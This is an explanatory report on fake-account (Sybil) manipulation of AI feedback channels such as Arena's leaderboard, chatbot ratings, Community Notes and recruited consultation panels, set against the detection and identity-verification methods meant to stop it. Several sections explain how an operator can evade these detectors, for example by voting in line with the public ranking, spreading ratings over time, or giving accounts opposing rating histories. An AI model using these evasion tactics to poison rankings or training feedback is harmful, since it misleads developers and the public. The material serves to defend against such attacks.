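The FCC's website didn't require commenters to open an account, so these false identities, unlike those sold by SIM farms, had no accounts behind them. A phone check would have stopped the student's software in its original form. At 50 cents each, 7.7 million verifications would have cost him 3.85 million dollars. The same check would have been a smaller obstacle to the broadband campaign, which had already paid about 50 cents per comment, although it thought it was buying real people's support.

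The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, though the campaign's organisers had ignored signs of it. Three of the marketing firms agreed to pay more than $4.4 million in penalties.

It is much less certain that the comments changed the outcome. The FCC voted three to two for repeal in December 2017, along party lines, and its chairman had proposed the repeal before the consultation began. The commission said it had not relied on comments without substance or on the many near-identical ones. According to the Attorney General, the industry wanted the comments to give the FCC political cover for a repeal, and the comments could have done that without persuading any commissioner. The repeal had been in force for almost three years when the findings came out.

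## How are accounts run by one operator detected?

Developers can look for accounts that vote strangely, have few links to real users, or act too much alike. These methods catch careless operators, but they measure how accounts behave, and real people who agree can behave much like accounts run by one operator.

### Comparing an account's votes with normal voting

A site with many stored votes can estimate how often people prefer one model to another. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues propose a likelihood test that uses such estimates to judge how unusual an account's votes are. If Pr(*x*<sub>i</sub>) is the probability that a normal user would cast the account's *i*-th vote, the test calculates

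$$T = -2 \ln \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(x_i),$$

which rises as the votes become less probable. The site then simulates many normal users and flags the account if fewer than 1% of them have a *T* at least as high.

Suppose an account votes ten times, always on pairs in which 90% of people prefer the stronger model. A normal user would pick the weaker model about once, which gives a *T* of 6.5. An account that picks it five times has a *T* of 24.1. Only about 0.16% of normal users would score that high, so the site flags the account. Four votes for the weaker model would not be enough, because about 1.3% of normal users would cast at least that many.

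The test has less evidence when an account casts few votes or the models are closely matched. If 55% of people prefer one model to another, a normal user would cast even the least likely set of three votes 9% of the time. An operator who stops each account after three comparisons could therefore vote any way in such matches without triggering the test.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues simulated an operator who always votes for her target model when it appears. If she picks at random in all other comparisons, the test catches her because she votes for weak models over strong ones far too often. If she follows the public ranking in those comparisons, she easily escapes. On a leaderboard as large as Arena's, her target appears so rarely that more than 98% of her votes look normal. The test flags only votes that are too improbable, so she doesn't have to imitate the odd choices that real voters occasionally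 make.

Min and colleagues tried the test on two versions of their method for exploiting every comparison. It detected one version until they made about 20% of the votes normal, which cut the detection accuracy to 20% but reduced the gain in rank by less than 15%. The other version was hard to detect even without that change.

A simpler check works against an operator who abstains whenever her target is missing. Min and colleagues suspended accounts that had given the same response 100 times in a row and discarded their next 200 votes, which removed 80% of this operator's gain. She can evade the check by varying her responses.

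Real accounts are also less consistent than simulated ones. Chiang and colleagues tested their earlier method, which compares the votes from one internet address with past votes on the same pairs. They used 25 visitors whose questions were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" a hundred times, and 25 ordinary visitors who had each voted at least 50 times. At its stricter setting, the method caught 13 of the odd visitors and wrongly flagged one ordinary visitor. The 12 odd visitors it missed had behaved oddly only some of the time.

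Normal voting also changes over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of how people judge the same models over many months, describes Arena's voters as "a large and changing public". A test built on last year's votes may flag new voters only because their tastes differ from those of earlier voters.

Since an operator can spread votes over many accounts, Min and colleagues also tried discarding individual votes. Their filter drops a vote for model B over model A if past scores gave A more than a 70% chance of winning. Their two attack methods still raised the target model by six and seven places, compared with nine or ten under a much looser filter. The filter can also distort honest results. If A beats B 75% of the time, it discards every honest vote for B and leaves A with a perfect record against B.

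### Publishing slightly altered rankings

An operator who votes to match the public ranking in order to look normal needs that ranking to be accurate. Huang, Nasr and colleagues therefore suggest adding random errors to the scores before publishing them. Normal users vote on the answers they read, so their votes still follow the true scores, while the operator's votes also reproduce the errors.

The site can then compare two explanations of an account's votes with a likelihood ratio:

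$$\Lambda = \frac{\Pr(\text{votes} \mid \text{altered scores})}{\Pr(\text{votes} \mid \text{true scores})}$$

Suppose 60% of people prefer model X to model Y, but the altered scores imply that 60% prefer Y. Each vote for Y multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote for X divides it by 1.5. If the site flags accounts whose ratio reaches 100, it flags an operator who always picks Y after 12 votes on this pair. If she picks Y only 60% of the time, the site flags her after 60 votes on average.

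In the simulations, larger random errors made copying easier to detect but moved models further from their true places in the published ranking. The leading models on Arena are often almost tied, so even small errors could put the wrong one first, and the company that lost first place would have good reason to complain.

The simulated operator copied the altered ranking, but a real one might recover the true scores. The proposal allows the site to show each user a differently altered ranking. If the errors in these rankings are independent, an operator who averages the rankings shown to 100 of her accounts would shrink the errors to about a tenth of their size. The site could prevent this by showing everybody the same altered ranking, but the operator could still refit the scores from any votes the site publishes, or have a language model read the answers and vote much as a person would.

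### Links between accounts

Social networks provide another kind of evidence because their users connect to people they know. An operator can freely link her own accounts to one another, but she can link to a real user only if that user agrees. Researchers call the links between false and real accounts attack edges. If there are few of them, the false accounts are only sparsely connected to the real ones.

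Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2006), in *SybilGuard*, used random walks to exploit this passage. A random walk starts at one account and repeatedly moves to a randomly chosen neighbour. If a network has *n* real accounts and *g* attack edges, a walk of *l* steps from a randomly chosen real account crosses an attack edge with a probability of at most

$$\frac{g\,l}{n}.$$

With a million real accounts, 1,000 attack edges and 20 steps, the probability is at most 2%, no matter how many false accounts lie beyond those edges.

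SybilGuard works without a central authority. A member accepts a newcomer only if a walk from the newcomer crosses a walk from the member. Each account forwards walks according to a fixed table, so two walks that pass along the same link in the same direction follow the same route from then on. False accounts' walks that cross the same attack edge therefore merge into a single path, along which only a limited number of newcomers can register.

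That number was still nearly 2,000 per attack edge in a simulated network of a million users. *SybilLimit*, an improved version of SybilGuard by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, reduced it to about 10. To outnumber the real accounts, an operator would need nearly 100,000 links to real users under SybilLimit, compared with 500 under SybilGuard.

A company that runs a social network can see every link and use a simpler method. *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) describes one called SybilRank. The company gives some "trust" to a few accounts it knows are real. At each step, it divides every account's trust equally among the accounts linked to it. After a small number of steps, the company divides each account's trust by its number of links and inspects the accounts with the lowest results.

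Suppose four real accounts, A to D, are all linked to one another, and so are four false accounts, W to Z. The only attack edge joins D to W. The company starts by giving A one unit of trust. After one step, B, C and D have a third each. In the next step, D divides its third among four neighbours, so only a twelfth of a unit reaches W. After three steps, the trust looks like this:

| Account | Links | Trust | Trust per link |
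|---|---|---|---|
| A (real) | 3 | 0.185 | 0.062 |
| B and C (real) | 3 each | 0.222 each | 0.074 |
| D (real) | 4 | 0.252 | 0.063 |
| W (false) | 4 | 0.056 | 0.014 |
| X, Y and Z (false) | 3 each | 0.021 each | 0.007 |

Every real account has over four times as much trust per link as the best-placed false one. If the steps continued indefinitely, all eight accounts would have about 0.038 per link, so SybilRank stops early.

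Cao and colleagues tried SybilRank at Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, with 11 million users. Tuenti's staff had been inspecting accounts that users reported, and only about 5% of those were fake. Of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked as most suspicious, about 90% were fake.

### When false accounts befriend real people

SybilRank did well at Tuenti because many false accounts there had few links to real users. But on Renren, a Chinese social network with 220 million users, over 70% of the roughly 650,000 false accounts examined in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) had no links to any other false account. Their operators had sent friend requests to popular users, who were more likely to accept strangers.

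Such an account is almost indistinguishable from a real one in the small network above. Suppose the operator replaces her four accounts with a single one linked to B and C. After three steps, the new account has 0.049 of trust per link, while A, a real account, has 0.051.

Many of these accounts were detectable from their friend requests. On average, real people accepted 26% of the requests from false accounts, compared with 79% of those from ordinary users. Using signs like these, Yang and colleagues built a detector that led Renren to ban more than 100,000 accounts in about six months. *Friend or Faux* (2020) applied a similar idea to new Facebook accounts that had sent only a few requests. Its method, SybilEdge, uses how different people respond to requests from real and fake accounts. Given a random false account and a random real one, SybilEdge ranks the false one as more suspicious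 over 90% of the time.

*Íntegro* (2017) describes a method that predicts which real users are likely to befriend fake accounts and uses these predictions to rank accounts. Boshmaf (2016) reports that in a later trial at Tuenti it was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank, meaning that a much larger share of the accounts it flagged were fake. Since precision can't exceed 100%, SybilRank's precision in at least part of this comparison must have been far below the 90% of its first trial. How well these methods work evidently depends a lot on how operators behave at the time.

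They also require real users to be well connected to one another. Yu, Gibbons and colleagues tested three real networks and found that random walks spread through them within 10 to 20 steps. But *Systems Applications of Social Networks* (2017) reports that walks spread more slowly in some other networks, and that deleting the people with the fewest links makes them spread much faster. Evaluations of SybilGuard and similar systems had deleted those people. On a live service, real users with few friends would be among the most likely to be mistaken for fake accounts.

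Most AI feedback channels have no network of this kind, because people who rate a chatbot's answers or vote on Arena don't befriend one another. A developer could link accounts that discuss the same subjects, but an operator could create those links without anyone's consent, so they wouldn't be evidence that a real person trusts the account. The developer would also have to start with some accounts already known to be real. *A Survey on Privacy and Security in Online Social Networks* (2015) lists this among the assumptions of graph-based detection.

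### Shared timing and targets

On the social network Renren, fake accounts with no friend links to one another still promoted the same spam blogs. Yang and colleagues grouped these accounts by comparing what they posted and when. Feedback channels can use this kind of evidence even if their users have no friend links.

SynchroTrap, a system built to find malicious accounts on Facebook and Instagram, groups accounts that repeatedly take the same actions at about the same time. It measures the overlap between two accounts as the number of actions they share divided by the number of distinct actions taken by either. If two accounts each comment on ten posts, and both comment on eight of the same posts within the same hour, their overlap is 8/12, or 67%. Two unrelated users of a large service would almost never overlap that much.

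A chatbot usually writes a new answer for each user, so two accounts rarely rate the same answer. A developer would have to compare the subjects of conversations instead, and decide how similar two conversations must be to count as a match. An operator can also avoid the comparison by spreading her ratings over time, for example by submitting 200 poisoned ratings over 100 days, at two a day.

FRAUDAR, another detection system, looks for groups of accounts and targets with unusually many connections between them, regardless of when those connections formed. Suppose 40 accounts each rate answers to the same five questions about an obscure program. That makes 200 ratings among 45 accounts and questions, or about 4.4 ratings per member of the group. The operator might try to hide this by having each account also rate 20 answers about recipes, but the 200 ratings remain. FRAUDAR also gives less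 weight to connections with popular targets, so such ordinary activity provides little cover.

The operator could make the group less dense by using 200 accounts with one rating each. The density then falls to about one rating per member, but she needs five times as many accounts. This kind of detection may therefore make an attack harder even if it catches nobody.

Copied text has become a weaker clue, because an operator can have a language model write differently for each account. Sean Westwood's survey agent passed almost all standard attention checks, but those checks test one participant at a time. His result therefore doesn't show whether comparing participants would have linked agents run by the same person.

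The operator can easily vary the wording and timing of her accounts' feedback, but the accounts still have to serve her aim. If she wants a chatbot to recommend one program over another, enough of them have to rate answers about those programs. An operator who wants to change the chatbot's general tone can spread her ratings over every subject, so there is no narrow target to find, but she probably needs far more ratings.

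### Similar effects on training

Accounts with a common aim may also push a model in similar directions during training. FoolsGold uses this similarity to detect them in federated learning, in which participants train copies of a shared model on their own devices and send the changes to a central server, which combines them. Werthenbach and Pouwelse explain that FoolsGold assumes false participants working towards one goal will send changes that are much more alike than those from honest participants, whose data differ.

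The server adds up each participant's changes over time and compares the totals by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two totals point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose two false participants have a similarity of 0.98 to each other, and an honest participant has a similarity of 0.30 to one of them and less to the other. To allow for honest participants who happen to resemble a false one, FoolsGold first multiplies the 0.30 by 0.30/0.98, which reduces it to about 0.09.

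Next, FoolsGold subtracts each participant's highest similarity from 1. The false participants score 0.02 each and the honest one 0.91. It then rescales the scores so that the highest is 1 and stretches the differences between them, which leaves the false participants with almost no weight in the combined model.

Werthenbach and Pouwelse reproduced the method on an image-recognition task, where it resisted attacks much better than plain averaging. But it compares every pair of participants, so the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of participants. A thousand participants make about 500,000 pairs, and a million make about 500 billion.

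FoolsGold also did poorly when there was no central server and each participant saw only its neighbours' models. An operator can then place her false participants far apart, so few honest participants see more than one of them. Werthenbach and Pouwelse's method, SybilWall, passes information beyond immediate neighbours and gave better protection. Attackers with fewer false participants were more successful against it, presumably because each additional one increased the chance of a match that would expose them.

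A developer could try something similar with ratings by calculating how each account's ratings would change the model and comparing the results. It would have to do this before unlinking the ratings from user IDs. If an account has only five ratings, much of its similarity to other accounts could be chance.

### Why most flagged accounts may belong to real people

Even an accurate test can flag more real people than false accounts if false accounts are rare. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts and 1% of them, or 10,000, are false. A test that catches 90% of the false accounts flags 9,000 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 990,000 real accounts, that adds 9,900, so more than half of the flagged accounts are real.

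In general, if a share π of all accounts are false, and the test flags a share *s* of the false accounts and a share *f* of the real ones, the share of flagged accounts that are actually false is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

With the same test, the result depends heavily on π:

| False share of all accounts | False accounts flagged | Real people flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are false |
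|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

If 1% of accounts are fake, the test could wrongly flag no more than about one real user in a thousand for 90% of the flagged accounts to be fake. The likelihood test's 1% threshold allows about ten times as many false alarms.

Small trials can hide this problem. In the trial by Chiang and colleagues, 13 of the 14 flagged visitors had behaved oddly, or 93%. But half of the visitors in that trial were odd to begin with. If the same error rates held on a service where only 1% of accounts were odd, the method would flag 5,200 odd accounts and 39,600 ordinary ones, so only 12% of its alarms would be correct. (With only 25 ordinary visitors in the trial, the true rate of false alarms could be very different.)

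A developer that cares only about the overall result might accept these errors. If it deletes all 18,900 accounts flagged in the first example, the false share falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and it loses only 1% of its real users. Losing those users would barely change the overall result if they were a random sample. But if all 9,900 came from a community of 20,000 people with an unusual view, the developer would lose feedback from about half of that community.

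A second test could in theory remove most of the errors. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, 8,100 false accounts and only 99 real people would fail both. But people flagged by one test for acting alike will often fail another for the same reason.

Cao and colleagues concluded that people should inspect accounts before a network suspends them. Tuenti's reviewers could each check 250 to 350 accounts an hour, so at 300 an hour the 18,900 flagged accounts would take about 63 hours. That workload is manageable, but those reviewers could look at photos, posts and friends, while an account that has voted three times on a leaderboard gives a reviewer almost nothing to inspect. A network can also use milder measures than suspension, such as giving suspicious users a puzzle, which briefly delays a wrongly flagged person but lets them keep their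 account.

### Why real groups look coordinated

In the earlier example, a patients' association asked its members to take part in a consultation, and their 1,500 comments matched in timing, subject and much of their text. If the members also rate a chatbot's answers about medication, their ratings probably push the model in similar directions. A method like FoolsGold might then give these 1,500 people little more combined weight than a few people.

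People can look suspicious without organising. Suppose 90% of all voters prefer model X to model Y, but 90% of Hungarian speakers prefer Y because it writes better Hungarian. A Hungarian speaker who votes ten times would typically choose Y nine times. A normal voter would have about a one in 100 million chance of choosing Y that often, so the likelihood test would flag the account.

A site could avoid this by comparing her only with other people who ask questions in Hungarian. But it would need enough honest votes in that language to know what is normal. If the site has only a few hundred Hungarian votes, an operator could cast many of them, and those votes would then help define what is normal.

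Graph-based methods have a similar problem with communities that have few links to the rest of a network. If all the accounts that start with trust belong to the majority, little trust reaches a separate community of real people, and SybilRank ranks its members near the false accounts. Cao and colleagues deal with this by starting from trusted accounts in many communities, but the company has to know a community exists before it can choose a trusted member from it.

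Even a shared internet address may be weak evidence that one operator runs the accounts. Students in one university building may all reach a site through the same address, and a rule that blocks the address after a few votes would shut most of them out. An operator who pays for home internet addresses would easily avoid the block.

A developer that suspects the association could check whether its members had used the service before the campaign, or ask each member a follow-up question. Past activity would be weak evidence, since an operator can buy accounts with plenty of it. She could also have a language model answer the questions, but it would be much harder for her to produce 1,500 different people.

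## What checks do AI feedback channels use today?

Most open feedback channels check only that a participant is probably human, or that she controls an email address or phone number. Some platforms that pay for ratings also ask for identity documents. Several public consultations on AI have recruited their participants instead of letting anyone sign up. Recruitment makes each extra account less useful to someone running fake accounts, unless she can fill the recruitment pool with them.

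| Channel | What a participant needs | Date of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, text comparisons | Apparently no account, but visitors face bot checks and rate limits | January 2025 to November 2026 |
| Arena, direct chats that turn into comparisons | A Google account or a lasting email address | April and May 2026 |
| ChatGPT ratings | A puzzle on some visits, and no phone number to open an account | Undated |
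| Outlier (paid annotation) | An identity check, including photo ID | Undated |
| Community Notes, rating notes | An X account at least six months old, a phone number no other contributor uses, and admission by lottery | April 2024 (lottery undated) |
| Community Notes, writing notes | The same, plus a record of reliable ratings | 2022 |
| Community Notes, AI note writers | An X account with a verified email address and phone number, and 50 test notes | June 2026 |
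| Collective Constitutional AI | Recruitment through a survey company | 2023 |
| PRISM dataset | An account on Prolific, which checks identity documents | 2023 |

### Arena

Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement*, dated February 2026, allows each person only one account. It also forbids false identities, automated access, votes cast in bad faith, and paying or accepting money for votes.

But Arena collects little information that would show whether someone is breaking these rules. New users sign up with a Google account or an email address, and giving a name is optional. Arena rejects temporary email addresses, but anyone who owns a web domain can create as many permanent ones on it as they like.

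Visitors to Arena may be able to vote on text comparisons between unnamed models without an account. Arena's list of features that require a login includes direct chats with a chosen model and the sections where visitors compare images and videos, but not these text comparisons. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in November 2026, lists no login step between typing a question and voting. If visitors can vote without an account, a limit of one account per person doesn't restrict them, and Arena has to recognise repeat voters by other signs, such as their internet addresses.

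By January 2025, Arena also had bot protection from Cloudflare, rate limits and a way of detecting malicious users, according to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. It was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from programs. Arena now limits how often people can use each model and how often they can chat overall, but its help page gives no figures, so outsiders can't work out how many accounts an attack would need.

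In August 2026, Arena was testing a daily credit allowance to replace separate limits. Text and code comparisons don't count against the allowance. Arena still invites visitors to cast as many votes as they like, although its terms forbid "excessive" voting.

Some checks come after the vote. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a filter, added in September 2025, that removes votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. Its stated purpose is to remove arbitrary votes, so it may do less against an operator who votes normally in most comparisons. In January 2026, Arena began applying its vote filters more consistently, and the rankings hardly changed. Either few bad votes were getting through before, or the filters miss the ones that affect the rankings.

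Two other changes make false votes take more work, though Arena didn't present either as a defence. Members of its Discord server could once vote on videos that other people had requested. Since March 2026, only the person who wrote the request can vote, so an operator has to request new videos for every vote. Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from direct chats, 10% of which it turns into comparisons between two random models. These chats require a login, and an operator would have to start about ten to get one comparison. At that rate, the 45,000 comparisons in the simulated move from second place to first would take about 450,000 chats. The operator can avoid these chats by using ordinary text comparisons.

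False votes that pass the filters may now have a longer-lasting effect. In July 2026, Arena's *Product Changelog* announced a way to rank models using reward models built from millions of users' preferences. If those preferences include false votes, they could influence the scores of models released after the votes were cast.

Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, sets requirements for AI models but none for voters. A model must be publicly available and usually needs at least 1,000 votes before it joins the ranking. If some of those votes date from anonymous testing before release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until it has enough new ones. This warning is useful because the company that made the model knows its code name during that testing.

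### Chatbot ratings and paid annotation

ChatGPT users sometimes have to solve a CAPTCHA, a small puzzle meant to stop bots. According to OpenAI's *CAPTCHAs in ChatGPT*, the puzzles reduce automated activity and spam and keep the service fast. New users don't need a phone number to open an account, as noted earlier, so one person can open many accounts and solve the puzzles on each.

OpenAI may filter ratings before training on them, using signs such as an account's age or past activity. Such a filter could matter more than checks at sign-up, because a developer can let anyone use a chatbot and still ignore most of the ratings.

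Platforms that hire annotators have a stronger reason to check identity, because they pay people. Outlier says it checks every contributor, but people rent out accounts that have passed the check.

### Community Notes

On the social network X, Community Notes lets volunteers add context to posts that may be misleading. The volunteers propose notes and rate one another's, and an algorithm shows a note publicly if people who normally disagree find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI programs have also been able to propose notes. People's ratings still determine which notes appear, and they now also help train some of the programs.

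A human contributor to Community Notes needs an X account that is at least six months old and has a verified phone number. According to Gadgets To Use (2024), the number must not belong to another Community Notes account, so an operator who wants 40 contributors needs 40 numbers. The average price of verifying an X account was 10 cents in the Cambridge index, so the numbers might cost only 4 dollars. But Community Notes may have stricter rules about numbers than X does. In 2022, when the program covered only the United States, Twitter (now X) accepted only numbers from trusted American carriers for it. The operator also has to wait six months or buy older accounts.

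Next, she has to get the accounts admitted. A representative of X told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that the program had 800,000 contributors and admitted new ones at random every week. Random admission makes it hard to bring in 40 accounts for a particular vote, but it doesn't reduce the proportion of false accounts. If 5% of eligible applicants are false, about 5% of those admitted will be too.

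Under the rules Twitter announced in 2022, new contributors can rate notes immediately but must reach a Rating Impact score of five before they can write them. They start at zero and raise their score by correctly identifying helpful and unhelpful notes. Rating therefore has a weaker reputation requirement than writing, even though ratings matter more for AI training because a model learns from them which notes people find helpful.

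The algorithm itself provides some protection because it estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings and gives more weight to agreement between people with different viewpoints. If 40 fake accounts always rate alike, it should assign them similar viewpoints, and their agreement should count for little. But an operator could give half of the accounts the opposite rating history, then have both halves rate the same note favorably. This would take more time and planning than casting 40 votes, but no additional people.

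### How ratings reach the AI note writers

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed using contributors' ratings to improve AI note writers, which they called Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback. X's largest AI note writer, the Community Writer, now does something similar. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who help run it, describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. One of its two writing models is a version of the chatbot Grok that they trained further on Community Notes data. In June 2026, the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed publicly.

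An outside developer can also run an AI writer. The developer needs an X account with a verified email address and phone number, and the AI writer must then pass three automatic tests on its 50 most recent notes. At least 95% of the notes must contain working links, and a classifier must find no abuse in at least 98%. The third test uses another model to predict whether readers will find the notes helpful. Of 65 accounts that started this process, 32 went on to publish notes for rating.

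After that, a program's daily limit depends on its hit rate:

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{H - U}{H + U + R}$$

*H* is the number of notes rated helpful, *U* the number rated unhelpful and *R* the number without a clear result. Notes with fewer than ten ratings and no clear result don't count. A program with 15 helpful notes, 5 unhelpful ones and 80 undecided has a hit rate of 10% and may publish 50 notes a day. With 25 helpful, 5 unhelpful and 70 undecided, its rate would be 20% and its limit 500. Each account has to earn its own allowance from human raters, so opening more accounts isn't enough. The Community Writer uses several accounts, partly for experiments.

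This system works well against a flood of poor notes, but it relies on the raters being genuine. A note needs about ten ratings before X can show it. But the Community Writer may delete one of its own notes after only three or four ratings if a statistical model predicts with high confidence that the note will fail, and it applies an ordinary threshold from five ratings onwards. Someone who controls a handful of admitted accounts might be able to get one of these notes removed before most contributors see it. The model accounts for raters' viewpoints, so three accounts with the same viewpoint may not be enough. Its training code is public, which would help an attacker work out which ratings would be enough.

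People can influence the Community Writer without joining Community Notes. X users can request a note on a post and suggest sources, and the program gives its specially trained model the most frequently suggested ones. These requests also help determine which posts AI writers see. To discourage bad requests, X scores users on how their earlier requests turned out. But a group of fake accounts that couldn't get into Community Notes might still be able to give the model a misleading source.

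X also has a newer feature, Collaborative Notes, in which an AI drafts a note and revises it in response to feedback. Only contributors with a strong writing record can start one. According to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), other contributors can then rate the draft and suggest changes in their own words. Someone with fake accounts could use these suggestions to influence the wording directly, without waiting for a new model to be trained.

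### Consultations with invited participants

In 2023, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies public participation in technology, on an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They asked about 1,000 American adults which principles a chatbot should follow. A survey company recruited the participants, and the organisers aimed for a group that resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and geography.

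The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. The organisers removed hateful, irrelevant and duplicate statements, turned the most widely supported ones into a set of principles, and trained a model on them. Anyone trying to influence the result with false accounts would first have had to get them into the survey company's pool.

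OpenAI first paid outside teams to design consultations, giving ten teams $100,000 each through its Democratic Inputs to AI program, announced in May 2023. The teams ran separate experiments and found their own participants, so the program had no single standard for checking who took part. In August 2025, OpenAI published its own consultation, called collective alignment, which asked more than 1,000 people in different countries to rank possible answers to difficult questions. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec and changed some of the spec's rules.

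### What an invited panel changes

With open sign-up, an operator who wants 50 votes opens 50 accounts. With an invited panel, she has to hope that the organisers choose hers. Suppose they draw 1,000 people at random from a pool of 100,000 accounts, 5,000 of which are false. The expected number of false members is

$$1{,}000 \times \frac{5{,}000}{100{,}000} = 50.$$

Chance makes little difference, since about 95% of such draws would give the operator between 37 and 63 seats. She needs 100 accounts in the pool for every seat she expects to win. At 26 cents per phone verification, 50 seats would cost her $1,300 instead of $13. She also has to register the accounts before the draw, perhaps before she knows what the panel will discuss.

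The draw doesn't filter out false accounts, though, so 5% of the panel is false, the same share as in the pool. In a vote between two options, the panel's 50 false accounts can reverse any lead of fewer than 50 votes among the other 950 members. The draw does give the organisers fewer accounts to check. A ten-minute video call with each of the 1,000 panel members would take about 167 hours, compared with nearly 17,000 hours for the whole pool.

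People can also decline an invitation, which may give false accounts a larger share of the panel than of the pool. Suppose 30% of real people accept and the operator always does. If the organisers keep inviting people until they have 1,000 members, the false share becomes

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.30} \approx 15\%,$$

or about 150 members. Organisers who want the benefit of a random draw therefore have to persuade most of the real people they choose to take part, for instance by paying them well.

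Quotas can cause a similar problem. To make a panel representative, organisers often reserve places for groups that rarely volunteer. If they set aside 50 seats for a group with only 200 members in the pool, an operator who adds 200 accounts claiming to belong to it can expect 25 of those seats. In a draw without quotas, the same accounts would win about two. Before setting such a quota, organisers need some evidence of membership beyond what people enter in a form.

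A pool that nobody can join at will avoids most of these difficulties. The organisers of citizens' assemblies, for example, often send invitations to randomly chosen home addresses. An operator can't add homes to an address list, so creating extra accounts doesn't get her more invitations. She could still pay invitees to vote as she wishes or let her answer for them, but she would have to find them first.

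### What a paid research platform leaves unchecked

A developer can recruit people to give feedback through a platform that checks their identity. For the PRISM dataset, published in 2024, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research and asks them for identity documents. To study how people from different backgrounds judge chatbots, they had the participants hold about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models and score the answers.

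The dataset links every score to a numbered participant and to that person's answers about their background and values. A researcher can therefore give each participant equal weight, compare groups, or exclude careless raters. A developer who removes all user IDs before training on the ratings can't do any of this. An attacker would have needed 75 accounts that had each passed Prolific's checks to control 5% of the participants.

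PRISM's participants had all chosen to join Prolific, so they were not a random sample of the public. Members of such platforms can generally also choose which studies to join. Someone running many fake accounts could have them watch for a particular study and apply at once, taking a larger share of its places than the accounts' share of the platform's membership.

The identity check can't show who types the answers later. A participant might rent out her account or use a language model to write her answers. The background information in PRISM was also self-reported. An identity document can confirm a person's age, but not her values or how often she uses a chatbot.

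## How can a system verify that each participant is a different person?

To check that nobody enrols twice, a system can use identity documents, iris scans or tests that everyone takes at the same moment. A personhood credential then lets participants prove to other services, without giving their names, that they passed this check. Neither step shows who controls an account afterwards. On one network that verified real people successfully, 23 operators came to control about 40% of the accounts.

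### Three claims that checks often merge

A sign-up check may support any of three claims: that the participant is human, that she has no other account in the system, and that she is a particular named person. A CAPTCHA supports only the first, since one person can solve many of them. A passport supports the third, but it supports the second only if the service records which passports it has already accepted. Even then, a person with two nationalities may have two passports and could use them to open two accounts.

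A system can check that each person participates only once without learning who they are. Some polling stations, for example, mark each voter's finger with ink, so officials can stop her from voting again without learning her name.

Collecting feedback requires the first two claims. A developer who receives 500 ratings wants to know that they came from 500 people, and does not need their names for that. Some consultations also require a participant's age or country, but participants can prove these separately.

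### What each method proves

A code texted to a phone number shows only that the participant can read messages sent to that number. US numbers cost an average of 26 cents to verify, so one participant may have hundreds. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues conclude in *Personhood credentials* (2024) that phone numbers, email addresses and even hardware security keys are not scarce enough to show that their holders are different people.

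Identity documents are harder to collect in bulk. Many passports contain a chip with data that the issuing state has signed cryptographically, so a phone can read the chip and confirm that the document is genuine. Holders of US identity cards often have to send a photo or video instead, which AI tools can fake. Fraudsters can also buy photos of real people holding up their passports.

Biometric systems measure the body. Tools for Humanity, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, developed one such system, World ID. To enrol, a person looks into a device called an Orb, which scans her irises. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies, the Orb turns the scan into a code of 12,800 digits. The system accepts her as new only if this code matches none from earlier enrolments.

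This comparison is much more demanding than unlocking a phone, which only has to compare one face with its owner's. If a system wrongly matches two strangers with probability *f*, and *N* people have already enrolled, the chance of wrongly rejecting a newcomer is

$$1 - (1-f)^N.$$

A false match rate of one in a million is low enough for unlocking a phone, but with 17.9 million people enrolled, a newcomer would match about 18 strangers on average, and the system would reject almost everybody. To wrongly reject fewer than one newcomer in 1,000, the system needs a false match rate below about one in 18 billion. Making the match stricter achieves this, but it also makes it more likely that someone enrolling a second time will pass as new.

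The result also depends on whether the device scanned a living eye. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman note in *Compressed to 0* that World, in its own white paper, expects that determined attackers may fool or compromise an Orb. World has published the device's designs, but outsiders can't easily confirm that a particular Orb follows them.

Other systems rely on people who know one another. *Personhood Credentials* (Ide and Sharma, 2025) compares existing verification systems, including two of this kind. BrightID analyses the connections among its users, and Proof of Humanity has members vouch for newcomers. Such systems usually start with a few members verified in some other way, and anyone can join if enough people vouch for them.

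Vouching is good evidence that a person exists but weak evidence that she has only one account. Her colleagues, neighbours and relatives may never meet, so each group could honestly vouch for her under a different account. Methods that detect false accounts by their sparse links to real users would probably miss all three accounts, because every link is genuine.

A simultaneous test avoids this problem because it is hard for one person to take it on several accounts at once. Douceur had shown that resource tests work only if everyone takes them at the same time, and thought that no large system could arrange this. Idena, a blockchain network launched in August 2019, did so for thousands of accounts. Every one to three weeks, all its members log in at the same hour and have two minutes to solve six picture puzzles. Each puzzle shows a set of images in two orders, only one of which tells a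 story that makes sense to people. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate from anecdotes that unusually quick people can pass on two accounts, or very rarely three.

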